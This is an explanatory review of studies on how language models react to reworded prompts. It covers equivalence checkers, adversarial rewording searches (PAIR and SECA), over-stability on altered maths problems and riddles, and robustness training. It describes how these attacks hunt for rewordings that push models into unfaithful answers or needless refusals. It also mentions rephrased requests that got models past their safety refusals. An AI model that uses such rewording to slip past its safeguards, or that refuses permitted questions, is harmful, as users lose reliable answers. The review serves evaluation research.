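The two people rejected 18.5% and 10.7% of the pairs that the checker had accepted, so its precision (0.815 and 0.893) was higher than that of SECA's checker. Unlike SECA's checker, it also rejected some pairs that the people accepted. The sample is larger than SECA's, and the paper explains how the researchers drew it. However, the two precision figures can't be based on exactly the same set of verdicts, because no single number of accepted pairs up to 150 gives values that round to both. One person's results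 may be missing some examples.

The two people agreed with each other (kappa 0.634) no better than they agreed with the checker. If each accepted about half the pairs, they disagreed on about 18% of them. They apparently found it easier to judge whether the target model's answer was unfaithful to the document (kappa 0.792) than whether two questions were equivalent.

The checker may be about as reliable as a person, but "correct" has no single meaning in this test because people can disagree about whether a pair is equivalent. A better model can remove careless errors, but if one person thinks a detail is essential and another doesn't, its verdict will still contradict one of them.

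Some disagreements come from missing context. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which mean the same thing only if the club is a nightclub. Showing both judges the surrounding text would settle that case. They could still disagree about whether a list of a company's subsidiaries should include those owned by its bank, because that depends on how strictly they interpret the request.

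A cautious tester keeps a rewording only if every judge accepts it, as *Same Question, Different Answers* does with its paraphrases. The paper also repeats its analysis with progressively stricter filters, and models still answer the remaining paraphrases inconsistently. This is stronger evidence than a result at one level of strictness, because readers who prefer a stricter standard can check whether the conclusion still holds.

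However, requiring unanimity also rejects more of the faithful rewordings. The judges may share a blind spot, which would make their agreement less reassuring than it seems.

### Disputed attacks

Sharma and colleagues print nine successful attacks with the original queries, extracts from the documents and the models' replies. Two of the attacks keep the original question and add a stray "A" or "(a" at the end. There is a good case that four others changed the question, although the checker accepted them all.

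One rewording changed "total number of shares" to "total number per share", and the checker judged the two equivalent. The best defence of that verdict is that "total number per share" has no sensible literal meaning, so a helpful reader would conclude that the user wanted the number of shares.

But a reader can guess what a garbled question means even if it isn't equivalent to the original. "Per share" usually introduces a rate, such as earnings per share, and a company's total number of shares is not a rate. Under the checker's instructions, a query about percentage shares is not equivalent to one about ratios, so by the same reasoning the checker should have rejected this pair.

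**"Initial suspected cause" became "leading theory".** The checker had some reason to accept this change to the Pohang earthquake query. The first suspected cause of an event is often the leading theory at the time, and the new query is also in the past tense. Without the document, the checker couldn't know that opinions had changed within days.

But given the document, the question did change. "The Yangsan Fault" correctly answers the original, while "the Jangsa Fault", which South Korea's weather agency named later, is at least as good an answer to the rewording.

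**"Competitors" became companies that compete "and belong to the same industry".** This is the closest case because competitors are usually in the same industry, so the extra condition may be redundant. If "industry" means financial services, all the competitors in Hercules Capital's filing qualify and the answer stays the same.

With a narrower definition, some of them might not qualify. The rewording also uses the phrase "which companies", while the printed extract lists only kinds of institution. A model could reasonably take this as a request for company names and reply that the document doesn't give any. Many people would treat the two queries as the same in conversation, but the pair is a poor test because something other than sensitivity to wording could plausibly explain the model's refusal.

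**The rewording turned a disease into an organism.** The original query describes a facial tumour disease in Tasmanian devils and asks for "the best description" of it. The rewording asks which "specific, modern biological classification" best fits "an organism" that spreads by contact and causes such tumours. The checker should have rejected this pair too, because describing a disease is different from classifying an organism. One could argue, though, that both queries ask for a label for the same condition and that "organism" is just a careless choice of word.

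The model replied "transmissible cancer", although the document calls the disease non-infectious. The reply may well be a failure to follow the document, but we can't attribute it to a change in wording alone.

Other printed attacks look sound. One rewords a question about a German warehouse, changing its "original purpose" to the "initial intent behind the creation" of the building. Gemma3-1B answered the original question by saying that the building was a granary. After the rewording, it answered that the aim was to transform the technology of concrete silos. The document mentions that technology as a result of the construction, so the second answer is wrong under either wording.

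The researchers chose which of these examples to print, so we can't use them to estimate how common disputed attacks are. But the examples show that a changed question can pass a detailed checklist even when one of the checklist's rules seems to forbid the change.

### How well do models detect paraphrases?

Benchmarks of paraphrase detection provide broader evidence, though most use ordinary sentences rather than prompts. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) combines ten datasets. For one of them, a semantics expert and a student decided which of 338 sentence pairs were true paraphrases. People had previously rated all of these pairs between 4 and 5 out of 5 for similarity.

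Only 109 of the 338 pairs, or 32%, were paraphrases. The two annotators disagreed on 56 pairs, giving a kappa of 0.63, almost the same as the kappa for Sharma and colleagues' two judges. The annotators settled most of these disagreements by discussion but never agreed on 13 pairs, which they labelled as non-paraphrases.

The researchers also tested whether the wording of the checker's question matters. They asked Llama 3 8B whether two sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content". The table shows how often it was wrong.

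| Term in the question | Pairs with different meanings | Pairs with the same meaning | The 338 very similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paraphrases" | 9.3% | 11.8% | 56.2% |
| "Semantically equivalent" | 1.2% | 41.0% | 37.6% |
| "Expressing the same content" | 1.6% | 36.4% | 41.7% |

Asking about equivalence made the model much stricter. It accepted fewer pairs with different meanings but rejected many more paraphrases. On the 338 very similar pairs, the model did worse with each of the three terms than always answering "no", which would be wrong 32% of the time. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and the researchers ran a compressed version, so current models should do better. But the result still shows that one phrase in a checker's instructions can greatly change what it accepts.

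More recent work also finds that reducing one kind of checker error increases another. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training safety classifiers to treat paraphrases alike. When its checker judged two sentences equivalent, it was right about 92% of the time. The paper reports only two wrong acceptances, which implies about 25 accepted pairs in total. Requiring more confidence from the checker raised its precision but made it reject more genuine paraphrases. The researchers preferred this because a false paraphrase harms the training data more than a missing one. The same preference makes sense for adversarial testing.

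Wahle's thesis examines whether models can identify what kind of change connects two paraphrases, such as a new word or a different sentence structure. Even advanced models did poorly at this. Training models on these types of change made them better at identifying duplicate questions on Quora, so a checker might also improve if trained to recognise specific changes as well as give an overall verdict.

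A checker's precision on a benchmark may not carry over to an attack, because precision depends on how many of the pairs are equivalent. Suppose a checker accepts every faithful rewording and 25% of rewordings that change the question's meaning. If half the pairs it receives are faithful, 80% of the pairs it accepts will be valid. If it receives nine unfaithful rewordings for every faithful one, as it might during an attack search, the valid share falls to 31%, even though its error rates are the same. The most useful validation sample is therefore a random selection of the successful attacks.

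## How often do models fail when the question really is unchanged?

Careful checking can keep most rewordings that change the question out of a test, but the failure rate still depends on how the tester chooses the rewordings. Searching for the worst rewording gives a much higher rate than randomly sampling ordinary paraphrases. Some failures would also have happened if the tester had resent the original prompt, because many models give different answers to the same prompt.

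Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 19 of 20 equivalent wordings and always fails on the twentieth. A user who picks a wording at random has a 5% chance of a wrong answer, but a search that tries all 20 is certain to find one. Suppose a second model answers wrongly at random 5% of the time, whatever the wording. A search that tries 20 wordings still has a 64% chance of finding an error, even though the wording has no effect. Sending one prompt many times would tell the two models apart, because only the second would change its answer.

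### The worst rewording a search can find

Sharma and colleagues measured worst-case failure in five models that they accessed through an online service: Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, MiniMax M2.1, and the nano, mini and chat versions of GPT-5. Each model answered questions about a supplied document, and a language model judged whether the answers were faithful to the document.

They used two *black-box* attacks, which rely only on the target model's replies, not its token probabilities. In PAIR, one language model writes a rewording, and others judge whether the target's reply was faithful and whether the question stayed the same. The first model uses these judgements to try again, for up to ten rounds in each of five parallel searches. The other attack is a version of SECA that favours equivalent rewordings whose replies score worst for faithfulness.

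An attack succeeded if the model answered the original faithfully but the rewording unfaithfully, and the equivalence checker accepted the rewording. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the five models.

| Dataset | Documents | PAIR | SECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailSafeQA | Company filings | 12–24% | 16–51% |
| ANAH-v2 | Texts on people, places and events | 16–24% | 10–40% |
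| FaithEval | Passages that contradict common knowledge | 35–50% | 47–70% |

The 70% success rate is for GPT-5-mini, which answered 72% of the original FaithEval questions faithfully but only 22% after the SECA attack. The 22% leaves out faithful answers to rewordings that the checker rejected, but these account for almost none of the fall. The success rate counts only rewordings that the checker accepted, and losing 70% of 72% leaves about 21%.

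The paper reports a sample of 100 questions per dataset, but every accuracy for these five models is a multiple of 2%, as we would expect with 50. If the sample was 50, GPT-5-mini's success rate represents about 26 of 37 questions, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from 54% to 83%.

A reply of "Unable to answer" counted as a failure if the model had answered the original question faithfully. Replies that refused, hedged or said there was too little information made up about 23% of each attack's successes. Some of these are real errors. For example, one document reports that chickens had fewer diseases after farmers removed the local hawks. Gemini gave this answer when asked what would most likely happen next. With the same document, it said it could not answer when the rewording asked for "the most probable subsequent event".

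An unnecessary refusal usually does less harm than a false answer, because the user knows to look elsewhere. If 23% of GPT-5-mini's failures on FaithEval were abstentions, the attack success rate counting only other errors would be about 54%.

A language model also sorted the successful attacks into five overlapping kinds of failure, including abstention, invented content and faulty reasoning. For SECA, the five shares add up to 81%, so at least 19% of the successes fitted none of them. Some of these may be faithful replies that the judge wrongly marked as unfaithful. Two people checked a sample of replies and confirmed 75% and 87% of those the judge had called unfaithful.

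Another weakness of PAIR as a test of wording is that its instructions suggest introducing ambiguity and adding subtle hints. An ambiguous rewording can have more than one correct answer. The equivalence checker should reject such rewordings, but it makes mistakes too.

To limit random variation, the researchers had each model always choose its most likely next token. Some variation evidently remained, because the success rates on FaithEval imply that the number of original questions each model answered faithfully differed by one or two between the two attacks.

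That is a small difference for a single try, but PAIR can try 50 rewordings, so even rare random errors could add up. Isolating the effect of wording would require sending each original prompt as many times as the attack sends rewordings. In the original SECA experiment, 30 tries at the unchanged prompt were enough to make some models fail on about half the questions.

Safety training can also be sensitive to wording. Sharma and colleagues cite research in which rephrased requests led models to produce harmful content they would otherwise have refused to produce.

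### Ordinary paraphrases

Subasic and colleagues studied how much ordinary paraphrases matter when a model grades other models' output. They had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each existing grading prompt. Five models then graded the same items using the original prompt and each paraphrase. The items came from 12 datasets of questions, chat replies and summaries.

The researchers measured agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges. Each wording counts as one judge, so a kappa of 1 means all five wordings always led to the same grade. For comparison, they ran unchanged prompts five times. The table shows averages over the five models.

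| What the model had to judge | Answer format | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 1 to 5 | 0.69 |
| Is the answer correct? | 1 to 5 | 0.47 |
| Is the reply interesting? | Yes or no | 0.39 |
| Is the reply understandable? | Yes or no | 0.31 |
| How good is the response overall? | 1 to 10 | 0.28 |
| Same prompt, five runs | Not stated | 0.89 |

Agreement was much lower across wordings than across repeats, so random variation can't explain most of the disagreement. But the repeats used a temperature close to zero, which removes nearly all randomness. At a temperature of 0.7, agreement between identical runs fell to 0.39. The average across wordings was about the same in the paper's main table, 0.40, although the paper's text gives it as 0.24. At the higher temperature, repeating a prompt could therefore change grades as much as rewording it.

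People were more consistent than the models. Ten paid annotators graded 650 items under the same reworded instructions, with a kappa of 0.80. However, the researchers rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, whereas an ordinary kappa can be negative. If they didn't rescale the models' figures the same way, the real gap is smaller.

Three people rated whether the paraphrases called for the same task. Their ratings averaged 76 out of 100, and they agreed well (kappa = 0.78). By a strict standard, though, some of the paraphrases changed the task. One prompt for rating overall quality lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail for the judge to consider, another lists coherence, informativeness and the user's needs, and a third lists accuracy and completeness. A correct but dull response could deserve a lower grade under the first prompt than under the third.

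The five prompts for judging correctness are closer to equivalent. They all tell the model to compare an answer with a reference answer and to check details such as numbers and dates. Agreement was better on this task but ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. GPT-oss-120B's score is close to the agreement between identical runs, so that model was barely sensitive to these paraphrases.

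A low kappa can also exaggerate how much the grades changed. Fleiss' kappa counts all disagreements equally, so grades of 7 and 8 lower it as much as grades of 1 and 10. For 41% of items on the rating scales, no grade came up under three or more of the five wordings, but many of these splits could be between neighbouring grades.

The figures for yes-or-no tasks are hard to reconcile. The verdict from the original wording matched the majority verdict in 94.7% of cases, but the reported share of cases with identical verdicts is only 32%.

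Overall, changing the wording hardly affected how well a model's grades matched people's. On the three datasets with public human grades, the best wording raised the correlation by at most 0.02 over the original. Rankings of the graded models were less stable on some tasks. In judging factual answers, rewording altered 43% of rank positions, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. On one set of chat replies, no wording changed the ranking.

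Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, tested simpler decisions. They asked five models 200 opinion questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases. One author checked all the paraphrases and adjusted about 7% of them. The models ran at a temperature of zero and had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither".

The three most consistent models, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave their own majority answer to a question about 90% of the time. With five paraphrases per question, that is about one answer that differed from the majority for every two questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were less consistent. The measure is lenient, because a model that chose "Yes" or "No" at random would match its own majority 69% of the time.

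Some of the dissenting answers may be reasonable. In the paper's example, the original question is whether higher education should be free. One paraphrase is whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden", which could cover rent and food as well as tuition. Someone could support free tuition but oppose paying students' rent without contradicting themselves. Opinion questions also have no correct answer, so the study measures how often answers change, not how often they are wrong.

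*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) directly compares paraphrases with repeats, using about 6,000 runs of each on OpenAI and Anthropic models. The prompts asked for product recommendations, such as the best CRM (software for managing customer relations). The researchers measured the overlap between two lists of brands by dividing the number of brands on both lists by the number on at least one.

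Cosmetic rewordings, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM", produced brand lists with an average overlap of 0.288, or about two brands in common between two lists of five. Repeating the same prompt gave more similar lists, so the wording had an effect beyond random variation. The overlap was only 0.135 when the rewording added a condition, as in "best CRM for a SaaS startup", but the condition changes the question, so the lists should differ. Even when the rewording is cosmetic, a different list isn't necessarily worse, since several products may be equally good.

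### Does rigid scoring explain the failures?

One objection to studies of prompt sensitivity is that rigid scoring makes models look more fragile than they are. Suppose a program marks the algebra question correct only if the reply is exactly "12". If a rewording leads the model to write "p equals 12", the program records a failure even though the model solved the equation.

*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, by Maiti and Chowdhury, supports this objection well. They had eight small open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result in JSON, a strict format that programs can read. They ran a base prompt and three paraphrases three times each, and all four prompts asked for the same categories and format.

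With the base prompt, 95% of Llama-3-8B's replies contained valid JSON, but this fell to 15% and 28% with two of the paraphrases. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 99% to 31% with two of the paraphrases. Yet when these models' chosen categories were compared with those they chose under the base prompt, agreement was often above 90%. A program that looked only for the category would therefore find little change, even where one that required valid JSON would record a large drop. Mistral-7B, by contrast, produced valid JSON at least 96% of the time with every wording.

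Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found that rewording can also make models stop giving one-word answers. Their benchmark, ParaConsist, has 150 queries, each with five variants, across four types of task. They tested five compact models from 2025 at a temperature of zero. When the original prompt asked for only a label or the letter of a choice, the models often replied to its variants in conversational prose. About 22% of the replies to these variants contained the correct label, and about 78% contained none of the allowed answers.

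The scoring in this test accepted a label anywhere in the reply, but it would still miss "favourable" if the label was "positive". The 78% is also a share of all replies to the variants, not an increase over the original prompts. Some variants expand the original text, and if an expansion made the request for a bare label less clear, prose would be a reasonable response.

Rigid scoring explains less in the other studies. Alhetelah and Ahmad's models had to choose one of three words, so a change from "Yes" to "No" is a change of answer, not format. Sharma and colleagues had a language model judge free-form replies, so their results don't depend on exact wording, though they do depend on that model's mistakes. The grades did change in Subasic and colleagues' study, but a measure that gave partial credit for neighbouring grades would probably show more agreement.

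Answering in the wrong format can still be a serious failure. A program that expects JSON may stop working if it receives a sentence, even if the sentence names the right category. But this shows that the model failed to follow the formatting instruction, not that it misunderstood the question.

### Results for current models

Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Subasic and colleagues included the newer GPT-5.1 in a small comparison and concluded that sensitivity to wording persists, but they measured whether its grades matched GPT-4o's, not whether those grades changed with the wording. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether larger reasoning models would fail their test in the same way. The successor to SECA, presented in *REALISTA*, did succeed against large reasoning models.

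In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including some of the strongest available to the public, on 544 tasks that are easy for most people. One task, for example, is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in families of four similar prompts.

Each model answered every prompt six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often each model would be right on a single try, on every one of four tries at one prompt, and on every one of 16 tries across a family. The table shows the top five models.

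| Model | One try | Four tries at one prompt | Four tries at each prompt in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |

The prompts in a family don't all ask the same question, so the fall from about 97% to 86% doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone. A variant has to test the same skill at the same difficulty, but it can rename things, reorder clauses, change details of a picture or have a different answer. For example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 3p?" could be a variant of the question about 24 = 2p.

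Most of the fall comes from having to pass all four prompts instead of one. If a model passes each prompt 95.5% of the time and its failures are independent, it will pass all four about 83% of the time. The actual average is slightly higher, at 86%, so a model that fails one prompt is only a little more likely than usual to fail the others in its family.

Repeating a single prompt gives a better measure of random variation. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try and 97.5% correctly on all four tries, so most of its few failures came from prompts it got wrong nearly every time. Weaker models varied more. GPT-6 Luna fell from 74.8% to 60.9%. For the strongest models on easy tasks, a tester would therefore need only a few repeats to tell whether a failure on a rewording was random.

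Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely failed the other three prompts. Something about that variant made it harder, but we can't conclude that it was the wording, because variants can also differ in content. Wording probably didn't cause most of the errors in this benchmark, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

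Rigid scoring is also unlikely to have caused these failures. A language model compared each reply with the reference answer under rules that allowed for different formats. Another language model audited the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly correct.

These failure rates are probably higher than on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering the original prompt in each family correctly 90.8% of the time.

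The models were more reliable when they reasoned more before answering, mainly on text and symbols. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passed all 16 tries in 55% of families at low reasoning effort and in 98% at high effort. On tasks that depended on reading an image, higher effort raised its score only from 67% to 70%.

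## What goes wrong when a model ignores a real change in the question?

A model that answered 12 to every prompt resembling "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" would pass any test made only of equivalent rewordings. It would also answer 12 when someone asks for p in 24 = 3p, where the correct answer is 8. Giving the old answer after the correct answer has changed is the opposite of failing when only the wording changes.

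The 3p prompt is a fair test of this failure if the tester scores replies against the new answer, 8, not 12.

### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, call a model *over-sensitive* if it changes its answer when the meaning stays the same, and *over-stable* if it keeps its answer when the meaning changes. They tested chatbots trained on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system by editing the user's messages. Some edits paraphrased a message, while others added a "not" or replaced a word with its opposite, such as changing "You need to install Ubuntu" to "You need to uninstall Ubuntu".

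The researchers scored each reply by how well its technical verbs matched those in the reference reply to the original message. The score should hold steady after a paraphrase and fall after an edit that reverses the message's meaning. One chatbot scored 5.94 out of 100 on the original messages and 4.25 on machine-written paraphrases. It scored 6.06 after negation and 5.85 after antonym swaps, neither a statistically significant change from the original. By this measure, paraphrases affected the chatbot more than reversals did. But scores this low mean that few replies matched the reference to begin with, so a steady score is weak evidence that the replies stayed the same.

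Their other experiment is more convincing. Two bots, each with a private list, had to chat to find the one entry that appeared on both lists. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word in the messages with a random one, except for names such as those of schools and companies, the bots still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 94% normally. The bots were evidently ignoring everything except those names.

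Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described the same failure in image recognition. They constructed pictures of quite different things for which a classifier gave exactly the same probabilities across all 1,000 categories. They called these *invariance-based adversarial examples*, in which the correct label changes but the classifier's output stays the same. They argued that standard training rewards a classifier only for predicting the label, so once a few features are enough for that, training doesn't push it to use the rest. Similarly, if a famous puzzle always appears in a language model's training data with the same answer, the model could learn to predict that answer from the first few words.

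### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommended that test builders also write a *contrast set* for each item, which is a few slightly edited versions that usually have a different correct answer. For example, one item correctly states that two dogs are face to face in a picture. Changing "two" to "three", or "dogs" to "cats", makes the statement false. The paper also recommended that experts write these edits without looking at any model's answers, so that the set doesn't just reflect one model's quirks. PAWS applies a similar idea to paraphrase detection.

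The researchers wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. They also measured *consistency*, the share of sets in which the model got every item right, including the original. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the datasets.

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions that need arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
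| Statements about pairs of images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |

A lower score on edited items could just mean that they are harder. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four datasets by having some of the researchers answer items that others had written. People scored 94.3 on original film reviews and 93.9 on edited ones. Their largest drop across the four datasets was 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model on the same dataset.

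Film reviews have only two labels, so we can estimate how often the classifier ignored an edit. If every edit reversed the correct label and the classifier got 93.8% of these originals right, then it got only the original right in 16% of pairs (93.8 − 77.8) and only the edited version right in 6.4% (84.2 − 77.8). In both cases it gave the same label to two reviews with opposite meanings, for a total of about 22% of pairs.

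A grammar parser did worse. The phrase starting with "with" modifies "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but it modifies "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. Since there are two reasonable choices, it must usually have made the same one however the sentence ended.

### Why one similarity limit can't prevent both failures

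One way to make a model less sensitive is to train it to give the same answer to every input within a certain distance of the original. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why this can cause over-stability. Applied to prompts, the argument is short:

1. The model must give the same answer to every prompt whose similarity to "24 = 2p" is above some limit.
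2. "24 = 3p" is above that limit.
3. The correct answers are 12 and 8, so the model must get at least one of them wrong.

Changing the similarity limit doesn't help if the changed question is closer to the original than a faithful rewording is. In the earlier example with invented scores, the 3p prompt's similarity to the original was 0.96 and the doubling prompt's was 0.60. A limit of 0.97 excludes both prompts, so the model can still fail on the doubling prompt. A limit low enough to cover the doubling prompt also covers the 3p prompt, which forces the model to give the 3p prompt the old answer.

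A better distance measure would avoid the problem if it always placed inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different answers. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the task, because with the measure and one solved example for each possible answer, we could answer any new question by copying the answer of the closest example.

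This result is about whether two prompts have the same answer, not whether they ask the same question, so it doesn't rule out a good equivalence checker. A person can often see that two wordings state the same maths problem without being able to solve it.

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on handwritten digits. One classifier was mathematically proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test images after any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers then edited digits by hand within that limit to make them look like other digits. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The classifier agreed with the judges on only 12% of the images. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that now looked like a different digit.

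Other robust classifiers had the same weakness. On automatically altered images that people read as a new digit, an ordinary classifier gave the new label 51% of the time, while five classifiers designed for robustness gave it 8% to 27% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other image task had strongly robust classifiers to test. Their experiments therefore don't show how large the effect would be in language models, although the argument applies to any kind of input.

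### Changed maths problems that look familiar

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models notice when a small edit to a problem makes a known solution unusable. They started with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection of competition questions. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each, changing as little text as possible. The original method still worked on the "simple" version but not on the "hard" one. Both versions had a different answer from the original, and another annotator checked each one.

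One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give a presentation in a specific order, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which is true for a third of consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. When the researchers repeated the problem 20 times, the model got it right half the time, and about 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

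The table shows accuracy for six of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. But the hard versions usually require more advanced mathematics, so a model could notice the change and still fail. To find out how many errors came from reusing a known solution, Huang and colleagues took problems where a model had solved the original or simple version but failed the hard one. They compared the wrong solution with the correct solutions to the easier versions, looking for cases where the model had kept an old assumption or applied the old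 method without checking that it still worked.

In a manual check of 20 errors, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorisation. If those shares hold for all such errors, o1-mini reused an old solution on about 8% of the 279 problems and Claude on about 10%. A sample of 20 is too small for precise estimates, and the person checking has to infer from the written solution why the model went wrong.

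A simpler method is to count wrong answers that match the answer to the original problem. These made up 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors (15%) on the hard versions, and under 10% of errors for most models. The count is lower partly because applying the old method to new numbers usually gives a wrong answer that differs from the original one. A tester who looks only for the original answer will therefore miss many cases in which the model ignored the change.

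Huang and colleagues also gave the models the original problem and its solution as an example before asking the hard version. With the example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 57 of its errors but made 27 new ones, and o1-mini corrected 24 and made 24 new ones. The researchers attribute the new errors to the misleading example. Some may be random variation, since the researchers don't report how many answers change when the same question is asked again without the example.

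The result matters for systems that look up similar solved problems to help a model. The researchers used each hard version as a search query and ranked the 279 originals by embedding similarity. The matching original nearly always came first, so such a system would probably give the model the solution that no longer works.

The 18 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are much better at mathematics, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The researchers expected reused solutions to make up a larger share of errors as models made fewer calculation mistakes.

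### Altered riddles

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The trick is that Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so "Friday" can simply mean the day.

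Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each riddle ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. A hundred people, by contrast, scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to write the rest word for word. Models that recalled more riddles were more accurate on the originals. For individual riddles, better recall was also associated with lower accuracy on the altered version. This supports the idea that models were retrieving a known answer instead of working out the altered riddle.

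The models varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually recognised that the trick was gone, while every other model used a trick answer on more than a third of the altered riddles. None of the models ran in a reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results may therefore overstate how often these models fail when they can reason first.

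Two earlier studies found similar failures. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones, often repeating solutions that no longer worked. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested 23 models on subtly changed elementary problems, and scores often fell by more than half.

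A model may treat the change as a typing mistake and answer the question it thinks the user meant, which would sometimes be helpful. *Recitation over Reasoning* tested this explanation by telling models that the problem contained no mistakes and to answer it exactly as written. Scores on the changed problems improved somewhat, so the explanation may account for some errors, but a large gap remained. The instruction also generally lowered scores on the original problems.

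The evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 is indirect. Kelly and colleagues included variants with different correct answers in their benchmark, and the top five models answered about 97% of all its prompts correctly on a single try. These models evidently take account of most small changes in easy questions. But the researchers wrote new prompts for the benchmark, so it is an easier test than altered riddles, where a model can repeat the familiar answer to the original.

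### Can training for robustness make models over-stable?

Training a model to ignore rewording could also teach it to ignore real changes. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) propose *Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing* (LAP), a training method that changes the numbers representing a prompt inside the model instead of writing paraphrases. They chose this approach after finding that the paraphrases with the worst replies tended to be further from the original prompt in the model's internal representation, although the correlation was modest (0.36).

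LAP alternates between two loops. In the inner loop, the model stays fixed while the program searches for the largest change, δ, that meets a condition:

maximise the size of δ, subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

J is the model's *loss* on the reference answer, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. J(0) is the loss without the change, and ε is a small allowance. If a candidate δ breaks the condition, the program increases a penalty until the search returns to the permitted range. In the outer loop, δ stays fixed and the program adjusts the model to make the reference answer more likely despite the change. The method also includes ordinary training on unaltered prompts.

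Fu and Barez tested LAP on 100 requests, each with ten human-checked paraphrases. A language model compared each reply with GPT-4's reply to the original request. The "worst" win rate is the average over requests, using only the paraphrase with the worst result for each request.

| Model | Worst: ordinary training | Worst: LAP | Average: ordinary training | Average: LAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.44% | 1.99% | 15.39% | 15.48% |
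| Mistral-7B | 0.01% | 1.59% | 12.62% | 14.05% |
| Llama-2-13B (40 requests) | 0.04% | 4.01% | 13.24% | 14.08% |

The gains are small, and the worst win rates remain very low. For Llama-3-8B, the win rate on the original wording fell from 15.06% to 12.56%. Another table in the paper lists a different worst win rate for LAP on the same model, 4.98%, with no explanation for the discrepancy. The discrepancy is larger than the gain of about half a point over ordinary training, so the improvement for this model may not be reliable.

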